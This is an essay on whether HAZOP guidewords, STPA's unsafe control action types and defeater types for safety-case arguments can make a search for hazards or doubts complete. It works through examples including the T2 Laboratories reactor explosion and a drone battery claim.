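# Guidewords, Checklists and Defeater Types as Ways to Make a Search for Hazards or Doubts Complete

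## What it means for a search to be complete

Guidewords, checklists and defeater types are prompt lists, fixed sets of cues that people work through when they look for what could go wrong with a system or what could be wrong with an argument that the system is safe. Chemical engineers have used them since the 1960s. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as NO, MORE and REVERSE to each part of a design. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects. More recently, people who review written safety arguments have begun to sort doubts into types and work through them in a similar way. Developers of AI systems now write such arguments too, so it matters how much trust these lists deserve.

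People don't guard against hazards they haven't thought of, and working through a list may ensure that they miss none. Whether it does depends on what "complete" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

### Hazards, safety cases and defeaters

A hazard is a condition or event in a system that could lead to harm, though definitions vary a little. Willey, Cutlip and Fogler (2021), in *Safety Module 1*, a University of Michigan teaching exercise, define it as a chemical or physical characteristic with the potential to cause damage, so a drum of sodium would be a hazard even in storage. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, defines it as a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss under some conditions, such as a runaway reaction. The difference usually doesn't matter, but it changes how many hazards a search is counted as finding.

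T2 Laboratories, a small manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive in a 2,450-gallon reactor whose contents gave off heat as they reacted. A pipe from the city supply fed water through a control valve into a jacket around the reactor, where the water boiled and carried the heat away as steam. A HAZOP team would combine the flow in that pipe with the guideword NO and ask what could stop the water and what would happen next. On December 19, 2007, the reactor exploded, killing four people and injuring 32. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. The investigators could not determine which part had failed, but they identified several possibilities: a supply valve stuck shut, a drain valve stuck open, a fault in the pneumatic system that worked both valves, a blocked pipe,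 a wrong temperature reading, or mineral scale in the jacket. Any one of these would have been enough, because the cooling system had no backup.

A safety case, which some industries call an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a claim, evidence, and an inference from the evidence to the claim. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, takes this structure from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who called the inference a warrant, and notes that safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable without proving it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, give an example claim from their work on small drones, "the battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight". The evidence might be a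 reading from the battery monitor before take-off, and the inference would then be that a battery with that reading holds enough energy for this flight.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim (a rebutting defeater), the evidence for it (an undermining defeater), or the step from the evidence to the claim (an undercutting defeater). Gohar and colleagues phrase their defeaters as exceptions, and they attach "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated" to the battery claim. If the monitor is uncalibrated, the battery may still be full, but the reading is no longer a good reason to believe so.

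Searching for defeaters is closely related to searching for hazards. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) write in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* that "a defeater for an argument is like a hazard to a system". Their method, Assurance 2.0, has a strict rule for doubts, but it applies only to doubts that somebody has recorded. Even a vague, uninvestigated one leaves the claim it points to, and everything that rests on that claim, unsupported until someone refutes the doubt, repairs the argument or accepts the doubt as a minor residual risk.

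The two searches can also overlap, because a gap in the hazard search is a defeater for the safety case, however well the case handles the hazards already identified. Hawkins works through a safety case for an insulin pump whose hazard log (the official list of known hazards) has three entries: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. The argument deals with each in turn. Hawkins then considers the challenge that the log may be incomplete. Experience with earlier pumps confirms that it is, since some patients have allergic reactions to the materials, a hazard missing from the log.

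### Why not just ask people what could go wrong?

The simplest method is to ask a group of experienced people, but they tend to remember what is vivid or recent. An operator at T2 would probably have named the drain valve, because it had already failed at least once during a run, but would have been less likely to name mineral scale slowly building up inside the jacket. Lihoutech's *Hazard & Operability Studies*, a consultancy's guide, acknowledges that many of the causes a HAZOP team identifies are fairly obvious, and gives pump failure in a cooling-water circuit as its example. Any benefit from using a list therefore comes from finding the causes that are not obvious.

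The results of a search can also depend on who carries it out. ICI, the British chemical company, developed HAZOP in the early 1960s after examining the techniques its divisions were using. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, ICI concluded that the quality of reviews depended too heavily on who was on the team. A formal method was supposed to reduce that dependence.

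People who write safety cases also usually want them to succeed, which makes confirmation bias a problem. This is the tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion one has already reached and to pass over evidence against it. A safety case starts from the claim "this system is safe", which makes it harder to look for reasons the system might be unsafe.

A notorious example of an incomplete search is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Nimrod XV230 was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers even though it had taken nearly four years to write and had cost more than £400,000. In passages that appear in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, he blamed a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because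 it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, wrote that researchers had shown a safety case free of confirmation bias to be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who research safety cases and reject some criticisms of them, accept this one as credible. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list accepted that safety cases might lead people to declare systems safe too readily, but objected to calling this confirmation bias because the writer wanted to keep the term for its original use. Whatever the tendency is called, if authors tend to stop looking once the argument reads well, a list that makes them keep looking is a sensible precaution.

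### Three meanings of "complete"

When a team searches for hazards or doubts using a list, "complete" can mean three things. It can mean that the categories are exhaustive, so every possible hazard or doubt falls into at least one of them. It can mean full traversal, where the team has applied every prompt to every part of the design or argument. It can also mean full yield, where the team has found every real hazard or every sound doubt, and a plant manager will most likely understand the word this way.

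These are only loosely related, as some notation shows. Let H be the set of real hazards, C₁ to Cₙ the categories on the list, and F the set of hazards the team has written down.

- The categories are exhaustive when H ⊆ C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ.
- With n prompts and a design of m parts, traversal is full when the team has considered all n × m pairs.
- Yield is full when H ⊆ F.

A team can satisfy the conditions for both exhaustive categories and full traversal and still have an F that leaves out part of H, because the first condition does not involve F and the second does not involve H. Full yield does not require either condition, since a lucky or brilliant team might find everything without any list.

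The amount of cooling water flowing to the jacket is either what the designers intended, less than that (possibly none), or more, so these categories logically cover every possibility for quantity. Suppose a team works through all of them. Under "less or no flow", it lists a stuck valve and a blocked pipe as causes, and writes that the reactor overheats, hydrogen builds up, and the rupture disk (a plate designed to burst at a set pressure) opens at 400 pounds per square inch and relieves the pressure. The team has filled every box, and the entry would have looked reasonable to anyone who knew what T2 knew. The company's chemist had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor, never above 380°F (193°C), and had seen no extreme behaviour.

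The entry omits a second reaction, in which the sodium in the mixture starts to react with the solvent above about 390°F (199°C). When the Chemical Safety Board had the recipe tested in sealed cells, this reaction raised the pressure by roughly 32,000 pounds per square inch per minute and burst the cells. The Board thought that a relief device set at 400 pounds, whatever its size, was unlikely to have saved the reactor once this reaction had begun. This was the worst hazard in the plant, and the team missed it even though they had filled in the box where it belonged.

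That team is hypothetical. A consultant told T2 that it needed a HAZOP, but the Board found no evidence that the company ever did one. The Board also thought that a comprehensive study would probably have shown the need to test how the reaction behaved, which counts in favour of the method. A prompt cannot supply chemistry that nobody in the room knows, but it can lead someone to ask what happens at 400°F. An honest team would then write "unknown, test it" instead of a guess. Much depends on whether people notice that they are guessing, and none of the three definitions covers that.

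The same is true of doubts. Any doubt about whether a drone's battery will be adequate for its mission has to concern the claim, the evidence or the step between them. A reviewer could record the uncalibrated monitor under evidence and a plausible doubt under each of the other two, and still never think of the weather. Gohar and colleagues' examples of such doubts include a wind stronger than anticipated, which drains the battery early, and a pilot who miscalculates how long the mission will take.

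The three kinds of completeness also differ in how people can check them. Logic alone can show that a set of categories is exhaustive, but exhaustive categories are easy to write and may not help anyone find hazards. For example, "hazards that involve water" and "hazards that do not" cover every hazard but are useless as a guide. An auditor can check full traversal by looking for blank boxes in the worksheet. People living next to the plant care about full yield, but nobody can confirm it, because that would require a complete list of the real hazards, which is what the search was meant to produce. People can only estimate it by planting known faults, comparing the findings of separate teams, or seeing what later goes wrong.

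Writers can easily slide from one meaning of completeness to another, as the Ministry of Defence guidance does within a few pages. It credits the guidewords with ensuring "complete coverage of all possible problems", which is a claim about categories. It says that repeating the guidewords at every step is tedious but necessary for a complete study, which is a claim about traversal. It also lists as an advantage that HAZOP "should identify all hazardous deviations", which is a claim about yield. Yet it warns that the method concentrates on single failures and may not catch combinations of events, which is hard to reconcile with covering all possible problems.

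Critics differ too. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, state that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness, and call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. Leveson objects that the older methods rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are "no longer complete", because software can now do exactly what its designers intended and still contribute to a disaster. Her objection is to the categories themselves, so working through them more diligently would not answer it.

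### Where completeness is supposed to come from

People have tried to make searches complete by relying on logic, experience and other people. The question for each is which of the three kinds of completeness it provides, and how anyone outside the team could tell.

Dividing the possibilities by logic produces a closed list. A flow is either as intended or not, and a doubt can apply to only so many parts of an argument, so a few categories can cover every case. Such a list can be drawn up without accident records, and future accidents should not add to it. It is not yet clear whether the categories remain exhaustive for systems more complicated than a pipe, or how much a very general category helps someone trying to think of a particular fault.

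An open list is built from past failures or reviewers' past doubts. Gohar and colleagues built theirs from published safety cases and their own drone work. They expect others to extend it and warn that such a list may reinforce known patterns and overlook new risks. Open lists give more concrete prompts than logic alone provides, but their value depends on how closely the next failure resembles previous ones.

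Another method is to have an independent challenger, someone with no stake in the argument, attack it. In June 2014 a reactor at Shell's plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, exploded during a start-up procedure that everyone took to be safe. *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk the report*, from the Dutch engineers' institute KIVI, traces that belief to a 1977 reactivity test done with a catalyst the plant no longer used. KIVI's *Boom what happened* records one of the lessons a Shell safety engineer later drew, that design teams must let outsiders help review their test programmes. Hawkins also wants independent review, but only after the developers have challenged their own argument at every stage of writing it, because developers who leave the objections to someone else can keep focusing on the evidence that supports it. We need to find out how much challengers catch that the developers missed,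 and whether a second challenger would catch the same things.

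## The view that a closed set of guidewords covers every deviation

HAZOP's guidewords are the best-known closed list in safety engineering. The method has seven standard guidewords and four more for time and sequence, and many users believe that they cover every way a plant might deviate from its design. There is a respectable argument for this belief, and engineers have since made similar arguments about software and control systems.

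### From method study to an international standard

HAZOP grew out of method study, a way of improving work by questioning each step of it, rather than out of an exercise in logic. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, traces it to 1964, when a division of ICI tried this kind of questioning on the design of a new phenol plant. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz*, the idea came from a production manager, Ken Gee, who spent three days a week for four months examining every aspect of the plant. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz is often credited with inventing HAZOP, but he didn't, though he wrote a short introduction to it.

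ICI had good reasons to try something new, because it was scaling up its plants quickly and some of them worked badly. Crawley mentions a paraxylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that ICI abandoned within six months of startup. In 1968 Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led a trial of the full method on a boiler plant.

Outsiders learned of it in 1974, when H. G. Lawley of ICI published a paper on it. That year an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people, and ASEMS dates the method's wide use in the chemical industry from that disaster. The Chemical Industries Association published a guide in 1977, which Lihou (1990) traces to a report by two ICI engineers, Knowlton and Shipley. The international standard, IEC 61882, first appeared in 2001 and was revised in 2016.

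The origin in method study matters for the completeness claim because method study works on a description. Crawley explains that a HAZOP team starts from a "word picture" of what the designers want to achieve and challenges each element of it with a guideword. A deviation is then any way that description could be false. Listing the ways a short sentence can be false looks much more manageable than listing everything that might go wrong with a chemical plant, which nobody can do.

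### How a study proceeds

The team first divides the plant into nodes, usually vessels and lengths of pipe. One node might be the pipe that carried city water to the cooling jacket at T2 Laboratories. The team then states the node's design intent, which is what the designers want it to do. For the T2 pipe this might be "carry cold, clean water from the city main to the jacket, fast enough to control the reactor's temperature, from the moment the reaction needs cooling". The team picks out parameters from this statement, such as flow, temperature, pressure and composition, and combines each one with every guideword. For example, combining NO with flow gives the deviation "no flow".

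For each deviation, the team looks for causes (the supply valve sticks shut) and works out the consequences (the reactor overheats). It notes any existing safeguards, such as a temperature alarm, and decides whether they are good enough. If not, it records an action (adding a second water supply) and assigns it to someone. The team then moves on to the next guideword, and eventually to the next parameter and the next node. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, notes that a deviation is a safety problem only if it has both a plausible cause and a hazardous effect. Teams used to write down only the hazardous deviations, but most now record every deviation they discuss, with a reason for dismissing the harmless ones. Without that record, nobody who wasn't in the meeting could check whether the traversal was complete.

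Pumfrey reproduces part of Kletz's study of a line that carries hydrocarbon from storage, through a settling tank, to a reactor. The excerpt lists two causes under "no flow", an empty store and a failed transfer pump. Either would cut off the reactor's feed and let polymer form in a heat exchanger, and a low-level alarm on the settling tank would warn of both. Under "more pressure", the excerpt lists someone closing a valve while the pump is running, which would expose the line to the pump's full pressure.

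An experienced engineer would probably have thought of these anyway. A worked example from ASEMS, about refuelling a ship at sea, shows the method's value better. The guideword REVERSE draws attention to fuel siphoning back out of the ship's tank when the crew disconnects the hose, and spilling on the deck and possibly into the sea. People could easily overlook this if they think of a fuel hose only as a way to fill a tank. The recommended fix is a non-return valve.

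### The guidewords applied to a cooling-water pipe

The meanings of the first seven words in this table follow Primatech, a HAZOP consultancy.

| Guideword | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NO | Nothing that the designers intended happens, and nothing else happens either |
| MORE | A quantity is greater than intended |
| LESS | A quantity is smaller than intended |
| AS WELL AS | Everything intended happens, and so does something else |
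| PART OF | Some of what the designers intended happens and some does not |
| REVERSE | The opposite of the intention happens |
| OTHER THAN | Nothing intended happens, and something quite different does |
| EARLY, LATE | Something happens too soon or too late by the clock |
| BEFORE, AFTER | Something happens too soon or too late in a sequence |

Some lists leave out the time words. In *Risk Assessment*, a University of Idaho textbook, Borrelli (2015) treats time as a parameter and applies the ordinary guidewords to it. MORE then gives "too long" or "too late", NO gives a skipped step, and REVERSE gives steps carried out backwards. The time words therefore seem to be a convenience, since a team can find the same deviations without them.

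Applied to the T2 cooling-water pipe, the guidewords might produce the table below.

| | Flow | Temperature | Pressure | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | No water reaches the jacket because the supply valve has stuck shut | Meaningless | The city main loses all pressure and the flow stops | Meaningless |
| MORE | The control valve sticks open, the reactor gets too cold and the reaction stalls | The water arrives warm and removes less heat | A surge in the main bursts the pipe | Meaningless |
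| LESS | Debris partly blocks the pipe | Water freezes in the pipe | Other users draw down the main and the flow weakens | Meaningless |
| AS WELL AS | Minerals settle out of the water as it flows and form scale | Meaningless | Meaningless | The water carries sand or dirt |
| PART OF | Water reaches only part of the jacket | Meaningless | Meaningless | Meaningless for plain water |
| REVERSE | Water from the jacket runs back into the main | Meaningless | Pressure in the jacket rises above pressure in the main | Meaningless |
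| OTHER THAN | Water goes somewhere else, such as out through an open drain valve | Meaningless | Meaningless | The pipe contains something else, such as air after a repair |
| EARLY, LATE | Water arrives after the reaction has already run ahead | See flow | See flow | See flow |
| BEFORE, AFTER | An operator opens the supply before closing the drain | See flow | See flow | See flow |

All six faults that the Chemical Safety Board thought might have stopped the cooling have a place here. The stuck supply valve and the blocked pipe belong under NO flow, the open drain under OTHER THAN, and mineral scale under AS WELL AS. The fault in the pneumatic system is another cause of the valve problems. The wrong temperature reading is a cause of LATE, because nobody turns on the water if the reactor seems cool. This is encouraging for the method, but finding the right cell for a fault is much easier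 after the investigators have named it.

Thirteen of the 36 cells are marked as meaningless, but some of those judgements are less certain than others. "No temperature" is meaningless for any pipe, and Primatech uses it as an example. "Part of composition" is meaningless only because city water has no ingredient that the jacket depends on. If the plant added a chemical to prevent corrosion, that cell would hold a real deviation, the failure of the dosing pump. Primatech recommends turning "as well as flow", which can also look meaningless, into a question about what else can happen while the liquid is flowing. Some liquids can polymerise and block the pipe, and some can foam.

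### Why the guidewords might be enough

The argument is at its best for quantities. Let q be the flow of water towards the jacket, and suppose the designers are happy with any value from a to b, where 0 < a < b. Then exactly one of these is true:

- q < 0, which is REVERSE
- q = 0, which is NO
- 0 < q < a, which is LESS
- a ≤ q ≤ b, which is what the designers intended
- q > b, which is MORE

These five possibilities are the only ones. The same reasoning works for anything that has an order, including time, since an event that happens must be early, on time or late. It also works for temperature and pressure, which need fewer guidewords than flow.

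Differences of kind need another argument. Let I be the set of things the designers intended to happen and A the set of things that actually happen. If A equals I, there is no deviation. If A is empty, the guideword is NO. If A contains all of I and something more, it is AS WELL AS. If A contains some of I and nothing else, it is PART OF. In every other case, something intended is missing and something unintended has happened, so the guideword is OTHER THAN. REVERSE is presumably a special case of OTHER THAN that has its own word because backward flow is a common worry.

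This works only if OTHER THAN has a broad meaning. Primatech defines it as complete substitution, in which no part of the intention is achieved. Under that definition, no single guideword quite fits a case in which half the intended things happen along with something new, so a team would have to record it as two deviations. Pumfrey defines OTHER THAN more loosely, as any result other than the intention, and calls it a "catch-all" that needs careful interpretation. Under the looser definition, the list is certainly exhaustive, because OTHER THAN covers whatever the other guidewords miss.

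Primatech makes the strongest form of the claim, that "any conceivable deviation from design intent can be generated" from a standard guideword and a process parameter, and calls this the power of the method. Primatech is not a neutral judge, because it earns its living from HAZOP, but its claim is narrower than it looks. The claim covers only deviations, and a deviation such as "less flow" is just the start of a hazard scenario, since the team still has to find the causes and consequences. Primatech also claims only that a team can generate any deviation, not that it will.

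A supporter could use it to answer the T2 example. The second reaction, between the sodium and the solvent, was hard to identify by examining the cooling-water pipe. But the reactor is also a node, and one of its parameters is reaction. Combining AS WELL AS with reaction gives "another reaction happens besides the intended one", which is what destroyed the plant. A full study would therefore have led the team to consider whether a second reaction could happen, though it could not have supplied the answer.

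Supporters also appeal to experience. Pumfrey wrote that the words had evolved over about thirty years, and that there was by then a high degree of confidence that an experienced team using them systematically would achieve an "acceptably complete" identification of hazards in a new chemical plant. This claim is weaker than Primatech's and has a different basis. It depends on the team, and it does not cover plants or systems unlike those on which engineers have used the words for thirty years.

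Crawley gives an example of the kind of success behind this confidence. In 1984 a HAZOP of drilling on the Clyde oil platform covered the diverter, a device that vents shallow pockets of high-pressure gas before they can cause a blowout. Its pipes led off in two directions. The guideword AS WELL AS led the team to see that the bends would erode, presumably because the gas would carry solid particles, and the platform switched to a diverter with a single outlet. The team also found that gas could blow out the liquid seal of a vessel that separates gas from drilling mud, and the designers made the seal deeper. Crawley thinks that these two changes could have reduced the damage on Deepwater Horizon, the rig destroyed by a blowout in 2010, where gas did blow out such a seal. The example is impressive, but a supporter of the method chose it, and it cannot show how often such studies miss problems.

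### Why supporters warn against applying the words by rote

In the 1980s, many teams simply read out the guidewords, as if these were enough by themselves. Crawley complains of untrained chairpersons who repeated the pairs of guidewords and parameters "in a staccato manner" and added nothing to stimulate discussion. Some teams applied every guideword to every parameter, even where the result was meaningless, and became so used to this that they objected when a leader left out a pair for good reasons.

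Primatech gives the clearest warning, on the same page as its claim about conceivable deviations. It says teams should not pick deviations from a standard set "in a rote manner", because they will probably miss important ones. It traces much of the problem to the design intent, which teams define before they apply the guidewords. Many teams choose their parameters from a checklist without asking what this particular pipe or vessel is for. There are only a few guidewords, but the parameters they are paired with come from an open list, because there is no universal standard for what a statement of design intent should contain. If nobody at T2 had thought of reaction as a parameter of the reactor, nobody could have applied AS WELL AS to it.

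The 2016 edition of IEC 61882 makes some allowance for gaps in the guidewords. *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (Primatech, 2017) quotes a new passage recommending that teams also consider matters such as access, isolation and the work environment, and another that suggests finishing with a "common sense check" based on a checklist. That check would be unnecessary if the guidewords were sufficient. The 2016 edition also drops a sentence saying that HAZOP studies generally seek to identify all hazards and operating problems. Primatech thinks the reason is that it is hard to keep operating problems out of a study of hazards, so the change may not be a retreat from the aim of completeness.

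Full traversal also takes a long time. Primatech allows two to four hours for a node of moderate complexity, so a plant with fifty such nodes would occupy a whole team for 100 to 200 hours. Crawley has seen mental fatigue overtake a team in less than five minutes, and advises leaders to stop when it does, even halfway through a node.

Removing the meaningless pairs in advance saves time. Crawley favours this and wants the leader to draw up a matrix of realistic pairs for each process. Under the 2016 standard, the leader should also choose the applicable pairs beforehand. Primatech accepts the practice but adds that the team should be able to suggest further interpretations for completeness.

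That seems right, and perhaps too mild. Guidewords are meant to start a discussion, but a leader who prunes the matrix decides that some pairs have nothing in them before anyone has discussed them. "As well as flow" is the sort of pair a hurried leader would strike out. It would be safer to leave the struck-out pairs visible, with a reason beside each, so that others can challenge the decision.

One of Crawley's own cases shows that a team may miss a deviation even when the guidewords can generate it. A saltwater tank on an offshore platform collapsed. After testing and rejecting one explanation after another, the investigators ran a HAZOP on the drawings. At one guideword, a team member slowly worked out that the slope of the vent line would let water collect at its end. The water would seal the vent, a vacuum would form, and the tank would be crushed. The standard guidewords could therefore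 generate this deviation, but Crawley says a HAZOP would "probably not" have found it before the accident. The investigators already knew that the tank had collapsed and were looking for a reason.

### Guidewords for software

A pipe has a flow, a pressure and a temperature, but it is much less clear what the parameters of a computer program are, or what the REVERSE of a speed reading would be. In the 1990s a group at the University of York tried to adapt HAZOP to software. *Experience with the application of HAZOP to computer-based systems* (McDermid, Nicholson and colleagues, 1995) describes trials on four systems. Pumfrey, a member of the group, developed the approach into SHARD (software hazard analysis and resolution in design).

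SHARD keeps HAZOP's emphasis on flows, but the flows consist of information. Pumfrey treats each transmission as a service, the delivery of a particular value at a particular time, and the final version of the method has five guidewords:

- omission, where the information never arrives
- commission, where information arrives although none was due
- early
- late
- value, where the information is wrong

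The York group started from existing classifications of computer failures, not from chemical engineering, and added commission, which their main source lacked. The case for completeness is, if anything, neater than for pipes. A message is either due or not. If one arrives when none was due, that is commission. If one was due and none arrives, that is omission. If one was due and arrives, only its time and value can be wrong, and both can be wrong together.

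The guidewords can describe even messages that arrive out of order. If A, B, C and D arrive as A, B, D, C, an analyst can record an omission of C from its proper place and then a commission when it arrives after D, or more naturally say that C is late. Pumfrey noticed that omission and commission are enough to describe any corrupted sequence, while the timing words alone are not always enough.

The first version of SHARD was more elaborate. It had six failure classes, because it separated wrong values that the receiver could detect from those it could not, and it gave specific prompts under each class for each type of data and each way of sending it. The prompts for a simple on/off signal, for example, included "stuck at 0" and "stuck at 1". When Pumfrey led a team that tried these prompts on part of an aircraft's electronics, the table of prompts was "much more of a hindrance than a help".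 The team argued over the wording, kept finding situations that the prompts did not fit, and then had to go back over finished pages to check whether the new wording raised anything new. After two days they had analysed only seven flows, although unfamiliar drawings and discussions of the method also slowed them down. They said they would have preferred to use only the six general classes.

Pumfrey concluded that the most important function of guidewords is as "discussion starters", and that a team must be free to interpret them in new ways. The logical argument for a short list is that general words may be exhaustive, but the York team liked them because they got in the way less.

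The freedom to interpret guidewords makes it harder to check that a search is complete. A later trial, on a computer-assisted braking system, took about 300 hours of work and produced 73 deviations for nine flows. Six guidewords and nine flows make only 54 pairs, so some pairs must have yielded more than one deviation. For example, "omission" of an output that should occur at regular intervals can mean that it fails once, fails for the whole period, stops halfway through, or fails every third time, and each of these may affect the brakes differently. An auditor can see that the team considered "omission" for a given flow, but not how many deviations it should have listed.

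Pumfrey, who designed these guidewords, treated them as a way to organise the search and did not expect it to find every deviation. During a trial on a warship's missile controls, he distinguished the deviations a system can exhibit, which only a "perfect observer" could know, from those the guidewords lead analysts to consider. The second set, he wrote, "will almost certainly exclude some which are possible". He also insisted that analysts enter "N/A" when a guideword has no meaning for a flow, rather than leave it out.

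### STPA's four types of unsafe control action

The boldest claim of completeness belongs to STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which starts from control. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls the system, list the commands that each controller can give, and ask how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) works through an aircraft's automatic brakes and gives four types of unsafe control action:

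- The controller does not provide the action. The brakes do not come on during landing.
- The controller provides the action when doing so is hazardous. The brakes come on during take-off.
- The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brakes come on too long after touchdown.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long. The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

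The *STPA Handbook* calls these categories "provably complete" and states that there are no others. The proof can be short, because at any given moment a controller either provides an action or does not, so the first two types, read broadly, already cover everything. The third and fourth give separate headings to two common problems, bad timing and bad duration. Braking too weakly, or harder on one side than the other, remains a subcategory of the second type. HAZOP would put weak braking under LESS, but both schemes cover it.

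The coverage also does not depend on how the engineers describe the command. If they treat braking as one continuous action, releasing the brakes too soon belongs to the fourth type. If they treat "start braking" and "stop braking" as separate commands, the fourth type does not apply, and the same fault is a stop command given too early.

An exhaustive list can still lack a useful prompt. Early users of STPA worked without the words "or lasts too long", which its developers added in 2011 after a more systematic procedure turned up unsafe actions that nobody had found before. Logically, the list already covered these actions, because holding the brakes on for too long is the same as failing to release them, and a failure to act was on the list. Analysts nevertheless overlooked them until the procedure made them look at each "stop" command separately.

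The four types also supply only a small part of what an analyst must write down. A full entry in the *STPA Handbook* has five parts: the controller, the type, the action, the context and a link to a hazard. Braking can't be judged safe or unsafe without a context such as "during a normal take-off", and the list of types doesn't help analysts think of contexts. Leveson and Thomas do tell analysts to recheck every type they have marked as not applicable, which is sensible for the same reason as rechecking the cells marked meaningless in HAZOP.

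Some people who teach the method make a weaker claim. 向山 (2025), in a note for Japanese engineers, argues that searching the control diagram directly for hazardous scenarios may lead to bias or large omissions. Working through the template is fairly mechanical, so according to 向山 it secures objectivity and coverage "to some degree".

The four types do not cover the causes of unsafe actions, so analysts still have to work out why each action on their list might occur. For example, a sensor may give the controller misleading readings, or the designers may have left out a signal that the controller needs. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for this step. One of its stated goals is to help analysts review how complete their scenarios are and find the gaps.

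## The view that doubts can be sorted by the part of the argument they attack

A safety argument has far fewer kinds of part than a chemical plant. It has premises, an inference and a claim, so a reviewer who has looked for problems in all of these might hope to have looked everywhere. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Eliminative Induction* (2013) that "there are only three types of defeaters". They borrowed the types from philosophers and logicians, who had developed them for a different purpose.

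### Pollock's two kinds of defeater

Most everyday reasoning can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Someone who sees a grey-looking wall and concludes that it is grey may be looking at a white wall in dim light. Philosophers used to hold that good reasoning had to be deductively valid, which would rule out reasoning of this kind. The American philosopher John Pollock studied such reasoning, which is called defeasible because new information can force people to give up the conclusion without giving up any of the premises.

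In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock describes two ways this can happen. Suppose somebody sees many white swans, concludes that all swans are white, and then sees a black one in Australia. They must give up the conclusion, although all the swans they saw earlier were white. The black swan is a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to deny the conclusion. A rebutting defeater need not be conclusive. If an ornithologist called Herbert says that not all swans are white, his statement is also a rebutting defeater, even though ornithologists are sometimes wrong.

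Now suppose that Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater because it gives us a reason to stop relying on Herbert, without denying that Herbert made the claim about swans or giving any reason to think the claim is false. Pollock's favourite example was an object that looks red under a red light. It may well be red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so.

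Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, date this distinction to 1970. They say Pollock left out attacks on premises because he wanted to know what people may infer from a consistent body of information that they take as given. Reviewers of safety cases can't take their information as given, because a test report may be wrong or describe an old version of the system.

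### Three places to attack an argument

Attacks on premises come into the framework of Prakken (2009), in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, which logicians have since developed under the name ASPIC+. An argument in this framework is a tree. It starts from premises, and each step applies a rule, which is either strict (it holds without exception) or defeasible (it presumably holds). Given two arguments A and B, there are three ways for A to attack B:

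- A undermines B if A's conclusion conflicts with one of B's premises, other than an axiom.
- A undercuts B if A's conclusion is that a defeasible rule used in B does not apply to this case.
- A rebuts B if A's conclusion conflicts with something that B infers by a defeasible rule.

A critic can't undercut a strict step or directly rebut its conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find fault with something lower in the argument tree.

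Prakken also used the three attacks to sort a more concrete list. Walton and colleagues had published critical questions for common patterns of argument, including six for arguments that rely on an expert's opinion. Two of the six challenge premises by asking whether the person is an expert in the right field and what exactly the person asserted. Three challenge the inference by asking about the expert's credibility, personal reliability and evidence. The last asks whether other experts disagree, which could lead to a rebuttal. It is mildly encouraging that all six questions fit the three attacks, although this is only one pattern of argument and Prakken did the sorting.

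The names of the types are less settled than the idea. For Prakken, "undermining" means an attack on any premise that is not an axiom. Goodenough and his co-authors mostly reserve the word for doubts about evidence, and treat a doubt about a lower-level claim as rebutting that claim. Prakken and Horty warn that several other logicians call an attack on a premise "undercutting" instead. A book chapter, *Argument Attack, Rebuttal, Refutation and Defeat* (2013), finds all these terms too imprecise and inconsistent to frame useful advice on attacking arguments. A reviewer who reads several of these authors should therefore check which part of the argument each one means by a term.

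### The drone's battery

The claim that a drone's battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight can serve as a test. Written out, the argument might be:

- Evidence: the battery was 90% charged at take-off.
- Inference rule: a battery that is 90% charged holds enough energy for this flight.
- Claim: the battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight.

| Type | Example | What follows if the doubt is right |
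|---|---|---|
| Undermining | But the battery monitor is uncalibrated | Nobody knows what the charge was, though it may have been ample |
| Undercutting | Unless the wind is stronger than anticipated | The battery was 90% charged, but that may not be enough |
| Rebutting | Unless an identical drone, prepared the same way, ran out of power on this route today | The claim is probably false, for reasons nobody yet knows |

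The rebutting example fits Pollock's definition but not a stricter one. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) requires a rebutting defeater to make the claim necessarily false. Another drone's failure makes the claim unlikely, but this drone might still get home. Under the stricter definition, the failure would presumably have to count as an undercutting defeater.

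The doubt about the uncalibrated monitor could be of either type, depending on how the evidence is worded. If the evidence is "the battery was 90% charged", the doubt undermines it. The more careful "the monitor showed 90%" remains true however badly the monitor works, so the doubt would instead undercut the step from the display to the battery, just as red light undercuts the step from looking red to being red.

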